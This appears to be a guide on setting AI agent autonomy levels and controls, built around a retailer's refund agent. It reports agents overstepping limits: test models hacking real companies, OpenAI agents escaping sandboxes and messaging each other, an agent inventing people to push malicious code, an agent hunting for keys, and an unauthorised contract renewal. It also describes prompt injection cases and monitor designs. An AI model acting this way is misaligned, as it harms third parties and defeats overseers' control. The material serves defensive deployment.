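Whether staff can undo an agent's action depends on the setting. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves its changes in version control, where staff can restore the earlier code, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process, where they can't reverse the result. Singapore's framework treats reversibility as a main factor in an agent's risk, along with the agent's autonomy and range of actions. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists two more factors from the framework, the field's tolerance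 for error and the agent's access to sensitive data.

Refunds are hard to reverse, since a customer who receives $20 by mistake is unlikely to send it back. The framework by Zheng and colleagues allows a supervised agent to act without approval even when an action can't be undone, if there is some other way to limit the harm. A low cap on refunds does this by keeping the loss to an amount the retailer can afford. However, a cap on money doesn't help if the agent reveals where a customer lives.

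The following rule of thumb turns these answers into a level on the common scale.

| What staff could do about an error | Highest level for the action |
|---|---|
| Notice it soon, and undo it or absorb the loss | 3 Controlled |
| Catch it by reviewing the action beforehand, but not reliably repair it afterwards | 2 Supervised |
| Not reliably catch it even when reviewing the action | 1 Assisted |
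| Not prevent unacceptable harm even if the agent only informs people | None, until the company redesigns the system |

An agent may reach level 4 only if every action in its workflow qualifies for level 3 and the company has the additional controls, such as policy checks at runtime and replayable records. This rule is consistent with the decisions by ExxonMobil and Anthropic, but a few cases aren't enough to show that the boundaries are right. A hospital would reasonably set them lower than a retailer would.

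### Set the level and its controls

The rule gives the refund agent different levels for different actions.

| Action | Highest level | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the complaining customer's order | 1 | The agent changes nothing and cannot open other customers' orders |
| Refund up to $20 to the original card | 3 | Caps on each payment and each day, with a check every evening |
| Refund more than $20 | 2 | A clerk compares the claim with the order before releasing the money |
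| Write a free-form message to a customer | 2, or 3 with restricted data | Nobody can recall a sent message |
| Pay into a new bank account | Prohibited | An attacker could name the account |

The retailer should register the agent at level 3, the highest level in the table, because its most powerful action determines which controls it needs. These include software-enforced limits, monitoring, a circuit breaker and a named owner. A level 2 label would be misleading even if clerks approved nine refunds out of ten.

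Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, the design of the controls is complete only when every limit on the agent's authority has a technical enforcement point. The playbook also rules out relying only on another AI system to protect a critical limit. If the $20 cap appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent isn't ready for level 3, and the retailer should keep refunds at level 2 until the payment system enforces the cap. Two people, the owner of the deployment and the person accountable for the risk, must then approve the profile, so that a team under pressure to deliver the agent can't as easily approve its own overly optimistic profile.

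Anthropic recommends using its questions to find the conditions under which a company would approve an agent. For the refund agent, "level 3 if the payment system enforces both caps" is more useful than a yes or no, because engineers can see from it what to build. Anthropic then opens a new agent to a small group and watches how the agent behaves before giving more people access.

### Why capability should not decide

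The owner of a capable agent may be tempted to skip these questions. Zheng and colleagues use separate scales for capability and autonomy, which helps prevent this. A company starts from the highest autonomy that the system's capability allows, asks whether the risk is acceptable, and chooses a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where the agent performs only single tasks that a person starts, the company shouldn't deploy the system in its current form.

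They argue that companies already separate ability from permission when managing employees. A person may be able to sign a contract and still need a manager's approval. Rating capability and autonomy separately also lets a company raise or lower an agent's autonomy without reassessing its capability.

The main example is an ExxonMobil system that repairs gaps in drilling data. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents that locate a gap, look for its cause in the logs and start a job to fill it. Each specialised agent reaches only C3, because it completes a defined task. Together the agents plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, so rating them separately would understate what the system can do, and the company rates the whole system C4.

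ExxonMobil holds the system at A3, below its ceiling of A4. An unchecked repair job could corrupt other data pipelines, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste a lot of computing power. The company wasn't prepared to let the system, however capable, work unsupervised on a platform its operations depend on.

Staff can check a repair against the true data and reverse it. The system's design limits the risk further. Each specialised agent works in chains of three or four steps. The system passes the user's identity to every tool, limits how often an agent can repeat a loop, and keeps audit records that nobody can alter. A supervisor watches the outcomes and approves consequential actions.

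A2 would also have been defensible. The system would find the gap and recommend a repair, and a person would run the job. This takes more staff time but removes the risk that the system starts a bad job itself. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that A3 is the only right answer, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree. A company that hasn't tested its way of reversing repairs should start at A2.

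Better rollback and more experience would support a move from A2 to A3, and worse operating conditions would justify a move back. The case for A3 would be much weaker if staff lost the true data they use for comparison. ExxonMobil holds the oil-field adviser at A2, but parts of it could move to A3 if they are narrow and reversible and ordinary software can check them reliably. A better language model alone would not justify A4 for either system.

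However, capability and permission aren't completely independent. When Anthropic upgraded its incident agent, the agent used the same permissions in a new way. A company can change an agent's permissions without reassessing its capability, but before changing the model, it should review the list of actions and the worst damage the agent could do. The level may well stay the same.

### Compare the agent with the company's governance

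An agent can pass all these tests and still be too much for its owner to control. The Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* addresses this by comparing the kind of agent a company uses with the quality of the company's governance. One axis of the model has adoption tiers, which Infosecurity Magazine lists as follows:

| Tier | Name | What the company is using |
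|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI | Tools that staff adopted without approval or the company's knowledge |
| AT1 | Vendor embedded assistant | An assistant that the vendor fully controls |
| AT2 | Platform integrated | An AI platform that works with the company's data but cannot run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | Citizen developer agent | An agent that staff set up without writing code, and which acts on real company data |
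| AT4 | Code executing agent | An agent that writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges |
| AT5 | Custom in-house agent | An agent that the company built, with its own control over identity, tools and limits |

The other axis is governance. At level 0, the company doesn't recognise that agents bring distinct risks, and it keeps few logs. At level 1, it runs pilots without defined limits on autonomy or rules for escalation, and responsibility is unclear. At level 2, it has formal policies and a named owner, and it requires human involvement in high-impact decisions, but monitors agents only periodically. At level 3, it matches oversight to risk, watches agents in real time, can halt them, and writes its policies in a form software can apply.

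These lists appear to be incomplete. The magazine also says that the first axis extends to multi-agent and federated systems and the second to adaptive automated enforcement, but its six tiers and four levels include neither. OWASP's full model therefore probably has at least one more step on each axis. A company citing a tier or level by number should take the number from OWASP's report.

Each combination of tier and level is a cell in a matrix. Cells are green if the governance matches the deployment, yellow if the security and governance teams may not see everything, and red if the governance is inadequate. Ariel Fogel, who co-led the report, told companies not to operate in the red cells.

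A retailer that uses a vendor's assistant to summarise documents is at AT1. If the retailer has a formal policy, a named owner and logs, its governance is at level 2. The cell for AT1 and level 2 should be green, because the vendor controls the assistant and periodic checks are enough for summaries that people read before they act.

The retailer's own refund agent is at AT5. If the retailer's governance is at level 1, there is no fixed limit on what the agent may decide and nobody is clearly responsible for it. By OWASP's definitions, this cell should be red. The retailer can invest in controls made for agents, such as live monitoring and an automatic stop, or reduce the agent's permissions until its existing controls are sufficient. Letting the agent only draft refunds would be quicker and would move it from level 3 to level 2 on the common scale.

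This example also shows a weakness of the matrix. The refund agent stays at AT5 after the retailer removes its power to pay, because the tier describes who built the agent and how. A custom agent that only reads the returns policy is also AT5, though it is less dangerous than an AT3 agent that an employee has connected to the customer database. The matrix is therefore a useful check on the owner, but it can't replace the earlier questions about what the agent reads and does.

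### Check the government minimum

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also puts resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature (quoted on the website TinyFish).

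Taken literally, this guidance would rule out most level 4 agents, which are meant to do consequential work alone. It is not law, but a company that goes beyond it should record why it considers the task low-risk or what justifies the exception. The Directorate's August notice is also strict, and recommends that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions.

Singapore's framework, which IMDA updated in June 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, is more permissive. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, because people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It also recommends regular audits to check that this oversight still works.

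Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the World Economic Forum designed its profile so that some sections can serve as evidence of compliance. A company needs to check whether its agent counts as high-risk and when the duty begins to apply. A refund agent probably doesn't count, but an agent that screens job applicants probably does, so its owner would need to plan for human oversight even if the rule of thumb allowed level 3.

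For the refund agent, the joint guidance matters more for the agent's access to data than for the money it refunds. The retailer can reasonably argue that a $20 refund is low-risk, but not that an account that can open every customer's record is. It should therefore restrict that account before the agent starts handling complaints.

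## Isolating experimental agents and limiting assistants to read-only tools

The refund agent may eventually make small payments alone, but it should start at level 0, working on invented complaints in a sandbox. It can then move to level 1, where it looks up real orders but changes nothing. Both levels carry risks. In the summer of 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. An agent that only reads can still leak customers' data or mislead the clerks who rely on it.

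### What a sandbox must exclude

The common scale's definition of level 0 doesn't mention the internet, which is a serious omission. An agent with a command line and an open internet connection can change other people's systems, even if it has no access to its owner's. A sandbox should therefore exclude production credentials, real personal data, tools that change anything outside the sandbox, and open network access.

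Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar requirements for companies that test its unreleased models on hacking tasks. By default, the test sandbox has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, and testers verify the configuration before every evaluation.

An agent can use a connected system without holding the credentials for it. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, Anthropic uses a proxy outside the sandbox to add the real credentials to each request, so an attacker who takes over the sandbox finds no password to steal. At level 0, the retailer can go further and connect the agent only to dummy systems.

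The retailer can check each exclusion before the first run.

| What to exclude | How to check |
|---|---|
| Production credentials | Search the sandbox's files and settings for keys and passwords. Try each one, and the machine's own identity, against production, which should refuse them all. |
| Real personal data | Ask who invented or generated each dataset. Have someone outside the sandbox compare its names, emails and order numbers with the customer database and confirm that none match. |
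| Tools that change state | Compare the tools the agent actually receives with the approved list. Call the dummy payment tool, then confirm that the real payment system received nothing. |
| Open network access | From inside the sandbox, try to contact an outside server that the company owns, both directly and through every service the sandbox can use. The server should receive nothing. |

Whoever runs these checks should do so from inside the sandbox, using the agent's own account, because the configuration shows only what someone intended and the agent's actual access may differ. The network check is easy to automate, so it can run before every test and catch a network setting that has changed since the last one.

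Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This is probably excessive for a refund agent with three dummy tools, but makes more sense for an agent that writes and runs code, if the company has people who can supervise the attempt.

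### The test incidents of summer 2026

Experiments seem low-risk because nothing in them is real. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, for example, a model had to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of text. The exercises ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, and arguably met the common scale's definition of level 0.

The prompt also told the model that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

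Four of the six runs hit the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. None of these models had to break out of a sandbox because they already had internet access.

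OpenAI's case is more worrying because the company had isolated its agents and tested that isolation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access but could install software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They also used the service to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

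In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. They had the service rebuilt and let the evaluations resume, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. The outside review doesn't settle what happened in those weeks, because OpenAI reportedly asked the reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

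The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access open during a hacking exercise and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

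Meta and Google had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular, according to a news report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

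### How far the incidents apply to ordinary experiments

These figures are a poor guide to how often a refund agent would attack anyone. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs but in only about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. AISI used one difficult exercise with internet access throughout, while Anthropic doesn't state how many of its runs had an open path to the internet. In both cases, testers told the models to hack something and removed safeguards that ordinary customers get.

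Those safeguards probably make a large difference. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same exercise by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. These are the companies' own assessments, but it's reasonable to expect a refund agent built on a released model to be much less dangerous than an unreleased model in a hacking exercise.

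Even so, experiments aren't low-risk by default. Anthropic assumed isolation that it hadn't verified, and a retailer could easily do the same with a cloud supplier's "offline" test environment. This kind of misunderstanding between two companies can happen with an ordinary model. If a supplier runs the sandbox, the retailer should check the network itself instead of accepting the supplier's assurance.

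The owner also cannot count on someone else to notice an incident. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. The first two affected organisations it reached had not detected anything. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. This is a critic's judgement, but Anthropic concedes that it generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact.

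### What the companies changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its hacking tests and added a monitor that watches for a model probing the sandbox or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The monitor blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation.

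OpenAI's main problem was a flaw that nobody knew about, which checks before a run can't find. OpenAI is therefore building its networks so that one compromised sandbox or service doesn't by itself give an agent internet access. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

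AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Its security team detected the July incident through a general alarm about unusual data transfers and stopped all runs within an hour, but some of the agents' actions had taken place three days earlier.

It is too early to tell how well these changes work. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test in which the exercise is misconfigured and has no permitted solution.

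Impossible tasks were a common factor in these incidents. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its exercise, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the agent had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. The retailer should therefore check that its invented complaints have an answer, and let the agent finish by reporting any it can't resolve. If a complaint is about an order that doesn't exist, for example, the retailer should count it as a success when the agent reports the complaint to a clerk.

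In the prompt, Anthropic recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a faulty sandbox makes the second statement false, the model may take a real website for part of the exercise. The instruction would still apply in that case, although it can't replace the network block.

A company that runs several experiments should also keep them apart. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that email, Slack and shared documents could connect personal agents, much as OpenAI's shared service connected its test agents, and let a harmful instruction spread between them. Giving each experiment its own storage is an easy precaution.

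### Making a tool read-only

An instruction such as "never change an order" doesn't make a level 1 agent read-only, because a planted message might override it. The systems that hold the data have to refuse the change. The retailer can arrange this in four steps:

1. Create a database account for the agent that can only read. Show it the order number, items, dates and refund status, and hide everything else about the customer. If the agent sends a command to change an order, the database rejects it.
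2. Put a small server between the agent and the database. The server accepts an order number, checks that the order belongs to the customer whose complaint is open, and returns the permitted fields. It offers no other function and doesn't pass on commands that the agent writes itself.
3. Keep the database password on that server. Give the agent a temporary credential that works only for this server and this task.
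4. Remove every other action from the agent's list of tools.

The last step is the easiest to take but gives the weakest protection. Anthropic lets administrators remove individual actions from a connected system, so that an agent can search records but has no delete action to call. But it warns that an agent with a browser or a command line may find another way to delete the same records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which for the order records means placing it on the database account.

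To test the arrangement, an engineer should try to change a dummy order through the server with the agent's credential, then directly with the database account. Both attempts should fail and leave the order unchanged. Asking the agent to change the order is a much weaker test, because a refusal shows only that the model declined this time.

If these limits hold, nobody can use the agent to alter or delete an order through this tool, even if they fool the model. Sure gives an example of an agent without such limits. An IT agent notices that a service is slow and proposes restarting part of it. Because it has inherited the credentials of a powerful automation tool, it can carry out the restart itself. With a credential that only allowed it to read performance data, it could still diagnose the problem, but an engineer would have to do the restart.

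### Limiting and recording what the agent reads

Read-only access doesn't protect confidential data. OpenAI points out that reading changes nothing, but that a company can't always undo a disclosure. In its example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send one by itself, but it has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them another way.

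The amount of data an agent can read therefore matters as much as whether it can write. Suppose a clerk at a retailer with 400,000 customers handles 60 complaints a day. A limit of 100 lookups per clerk per day leaves room for busy days. An attacker who takes over one clerk's session could then get at most 100 orders a day, but without the limit might copy the whole database overnight. The server, not the agent, should count the lookups.

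Some tools that only fetch information can also send data outside the company. When an agent opens a web page, the outside server receives the requested address, and an agent under an attacker's influence could include a customer's details in that address. The tool would still pass the write test because it changes nothing in the retailer's systems.

The list of approved destinations that Anthropic recommends would block this. At level 1, the refund agent doesn't write to customers, so the list can be limited to the order server, the policy documents and the company that runs the model. The retailer should also find out what each permitted service can reach, since OpenAI's agents got out through a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as one by one.

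Unless the retailer runs the model itself, the list will include the model's supplier, and whatever the agent reads may go there for processing. The retailer should settle how long the supplier keeps this data before the agent opens its first real order.

Logs are important for a read-only agent because reading leaves no trace in the records themselves. OpenAI's minimum for logs includes who started the task, which agent acted, which tool and destination it used, the control decisions and the result. The refund agent's log should also include each order number, so that the retailer can tell which customers to warn after a leak.

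The log can itself create a privacy problem. Anthropic notes that Claude Cowork's activity stream includes the text of users' prompts by default, and a clerk may well paste a customer's complaint into a prompt. Before switching on the log, the retailer should decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

### Testing the answers

An agent that can't change records can still give a wrong answer. Sure describes a hypothetical case in which a manager asks an HR agent about an employee's leave. The employee's location has a stricter rule, but the agent retrieves an outdated policy and remembers an exception made for somebody else. It could easily give a confident answer based on those two sources. The agent should instead apply the current local rule, disregard the outdated policy and refer any request for an exception to a person.

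The retailer can build similar traps into its accuracy tests. A senior clerk might first decide the right outcome for 100 old complaints, with the names removed. Some should include an outdated returns policy alongside the current one, or a note about a favour to another customer. In a few, the right answer should be to ask a supervisor. The retailer should report the results for these difficult cases separately, because an agent that gets 95 out of 100 right may have failed every case with an outdated policy.

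How accurate an agent must be depends on what people do with its answers. Sure gives the example of an agent that summarises company results for executives. It makes no transactions but can influence very large decisions, so Sure would check whether it communicates uncertainty and separates analysis from recommendation. Level 1 restricts what the agent can do to a system, but a bad summary could still cost more than a mistaken $20 refund.

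### Measuring over-reliance on advice

Accuracy tests measure only the agent, but the harm from its mistakes also depends on whether clerks catch them. Gartner recommends training to counter automation bias. IT-Online's report of this advice includes no figures for how often people accept wrong suggestions or how much training helps.

The retailer can measure this with its own clerks. It takes 200 settled complaints and divides the clerks at random into two groups. One group decides the complaints without the agent. The other also sees the agent's recommendations, 20 of which the testers have deliberately made wrong. No customer is affected, because the complaints are already closed.

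Suppose clerks working alone make the wrong decision in 15% of cases. With correct advice, this falls to 5%, but with wrong advice it rises to 40%. The 25-point increase over working alone is the effect of over-reliance. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the overall error rate with advice is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40%, or 6.75%, which is less than half the rate without it. The agent would increase the clerks' errors only if it were wrong more than about 29% of the time.

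However, the average can hide a serious problem. In this example, about 30% of the remaining errors come from the 5% of cases where the agent is wrong. If those cases are mostly complaints about dangerous products, the retailer shouldn't accept the result just because the clerks do better overall. It could have clerks record their own decision on such complaints before they see the advice, then repeat the test to see whether this helps.

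People can also trust a machine too little. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The retailer should also count how often clerks reject correct advice, because training that only makes clerks more suspicious could lead them to reject more of it, even as they accept less wrong advice.

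### Signs that a read-only agent is not

An agent can keep its read-only label while its access grows. The retailer should reassess the agent if it finds any of these signs:

- A test write with the agent's credential succeeds, or a system's change history lists the agent's account as an author.
- The agent uses an employee's login or an automation tool's credentials, and so can do whatever they allow.
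- It has a browser, a command line or a way to run code, even though none of its listed tools can write.
- A supplier has updated one of its connectors. OpenAI warns that a connector that only reads today may gain a write action or a new destination, and advises blocking additions until their owner has reviewed them.
- It can send messages to a person or another agent that acts on them, as Anthropic's incident agent did when it requested a code fix.
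- It can save notes that it or other agents read later. A false note about the returns policy could affect every complaint that follows.
- Its lookups have side effects. Opening an email may mark it as read, for example, and following a link may confirm an order or cancel a subscription.

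## Letting an agent act with scoped permissions and human approval

At level 2, a person must approve each change the agent prepares, as when a clerk approves a refund of more than $20. Permissions limit what the agent could do if approval failed, and approval can stop actions that the permissions allow but the company doesn't want. The permissions deserve attention first, because in recent experiments people approved from a quarter to more than four-fifths of the harmful or unauthorised requests they saw.

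### Five limits on a permission

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task needs. A permission can be too broad in five ways, and the refund agent needs a limit on each.

| Limit | Too broad | Scoped to one complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Which action | Any function of the payment system | A refund to the card the customer paid with |
| Which records | Every order | The order in the open complaint |
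| What amount | Anything up to the department's limit | The price of the returned items, minus earlier refunds |
| On whose behalf | "Customer service" | The clerk handling the complaint |
| For how long | Until somebody removes the access | Until the complaint closes |

A connection to a system usually offers more actions than the task requires. OpenAI points out that one connection to a ticket service may let an agent search tickets, change them, send messages outside the company and administer the service, although these actions carry different risks. *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the invoice software company Basware, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent may need to read a supplier's record, but it shouldn't be able to change the bank details in it.

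Limiting which records an agent can access matters most when an attacker or a bad guess directs it to the wrong record. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a ticket with a planted instruction to include another customer's details in the reply. The agent complies. It can read those details because someone gave it an existing integration's access to the entire customer table for a two-week pilot, and both the agent and its access remained after the pilot ended. If the agent had had access to only one customer's record, the lookup would have failed.

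The amount an agent may refund should depend on the order as well as on a general limit. Even if a clerk may refund up to $500, the agent should not be able to refund $500 for a $60 lamp. The payment system should check the clerk's permissions as well as the agent's. Otherwise, a clerk who may refund only $200 could ask the agent to refund more.

### An identity of its own

A service account separates the refund agent's actions from a clerk's, but if two agents share it, the log can't show which one paid a refund. Borah therefore recommends giving every agent its own identity, not shared with another agent or a human administrator.

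An agent that inherits a user's rights gets permissions that have nothing to do with its task. For example, if a finance manager can both approve and pay invoices, an agent with the manager's rights can approve an invoice and then pay it.

Agents also sometimes use credentials that nobody meant to give them, so in practice an agent's permissions include any key it can find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other keys. The agent was trying to finish its work, and no attacker was involved.

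Short-lived credentials reduce these risks. OpenAI recommends that the clerk's request create a task token, a digital pass that identifies the clerk, the agent's running software and the permitted purpose. When the agent needs to use another system, a trusted service exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works only for that system and action. The system then makes its own check before acting.

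At level 2, the service should issue the payment credential only after the clerk approves the refund, so the agent has no way to pay while it waits.

Borah suggests that a credential should expire in less time than the company takes to detect misuse. If detection takes three days, a thief can use a year-long key for all three days but a one-hour key for only an hour, provided the thief can't renew it. Borah also warns that moving a powerful password into a secure vault doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for agents, and presents no trial of these recommendations. They are still sensible, and a company can test the most important one by revoking a credential and timing how long it keeps working.

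The test should cover both ending the refund agent's task and revoking its credentials, because staff need to do both to stop it. OpenAI explains that ending a task may leave a credential valid in another system, and that revoking a credential may not stop work already under way.

### A payment within reach but outside the task

OpenAI gives an example of an agent that pays approved invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the vendor and amount are acceptable, renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do.

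If a job can't continue until a subscription is renewed, an employee would probably recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask somebody. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. An agent may infer that the renewal is part of the job because the job depends on it.

Suppose the renewal costs $1,200 a year and the agent may pay up to $5,000. The payment goes through because it is under the limit, which doesn't check whether the company still wants the service, who may sign the contract or how long the new term lasts. A limit of $1,000 would stop this renewal, but it would also block ordinary $1,500 invoices and still allow a $900 renewal. The $75,000 payment in Sure's example is easier to catch because the amount itself requires another approval.

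A limit on the action works better. If the payment system pays only invoices that an employee has approved, the renewal fails because no such invoice exists. The agent must not be able to create or approve invoices, or it could supply the missing one.

With only the narrower permission, the payment fails and the subscription may lapse. An independent approval step sends the request to someone authorized to sign contracts, who can renew, negotiate or switch to another vendor. For the step to be independent, the agent shouldn't be able to grant the approval, choose who gives it or change the request afterwards.

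OpenAI suggests asking what the most consequential action is that an agent can complete before someone else has to decide. For this agent, the answer should be paying an invoice that an employee has approved. Those routine payments are at level 3 on the common scale because nobody approves each payment, while the renewal belongs at level 2.

### From request to executed action

An approval request may not contain all the information a reviewer needs to make a good decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted note in a vendor's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient, the tool and the file name all look fine.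 The reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the user asked for and where the file's contents came from.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20, and each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
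| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Linking the facts into one statement may have helped further, but the groups were small and the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The fuller screens also took reviewers about twice as long and led them to reject slightly more safe requests. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers did equally badly with both fuller screens, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

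For a refund, the approval screen should show the customer's complaint, the order, earlier refunds, the exact amount and the card that will receive it. These details should come from the retailer's own records so that the clerk doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did. An agent under an attacker's influence could write a convincing but misleading summary.

The request should also state why it needs a person, so the clerk knows what to check. If the reason is "over $20", the clerk compares the amount with the order, while "second refund for this item" calls for a different check. TechRadar's contributor adds that reviewers need enough time and the freedom to refuse. A clerk whose manager complains about every delayed refund has little freedom to refuse one.

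The clerk needs more choices than approving or refusing a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a clerk refuses a $60 refund because the customer hasn't returned the lamp, the agent shouldn't then request three $20 refunds. The clerk might also want to correct the amount, ask the customer for a photo or pass the case to a supervisor.

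The system then records the decision. Besides the usual log entries, the record should show who approved or refused the request and what that person saw. Without a copy of the screen, an investigator can't tell whether the clerk ignored a warning or was never shown one.

Finally, the system must carry out exactly the action the clerk approved. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying the approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes. The retailer can give each approval a single-use number linked to the order, amount and card, and have the payment system reject any request that doesn't match. The approval should also expire, because another clerk might refund the order while the first request waits. To test this, an engineer can approve a dummy refund, change the amount by a cent and try to pay it, then try to use the original approval twice. Only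 the first payment of the original amount should succeed.

### How people approve in practice

Some of the largest data sets come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97%. These high rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they do examine some requests, but people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design.

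A better test is to show people something they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

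Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose own files were at risk. The exact rate may not apply elsewhere, but the drop during a session is a strong reason for caution about asking one person to review hundreds of prompts.

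People who aren't software developers also approve many actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. Approval varied a lot by action, with 30 of the 34 approving an unnecessary call to the airport but only 7 approving a public post about the user's travels.

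Over longer periods, reviewers seem to become more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, comments per review fell by 22%. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality, so reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the agents' code improved.

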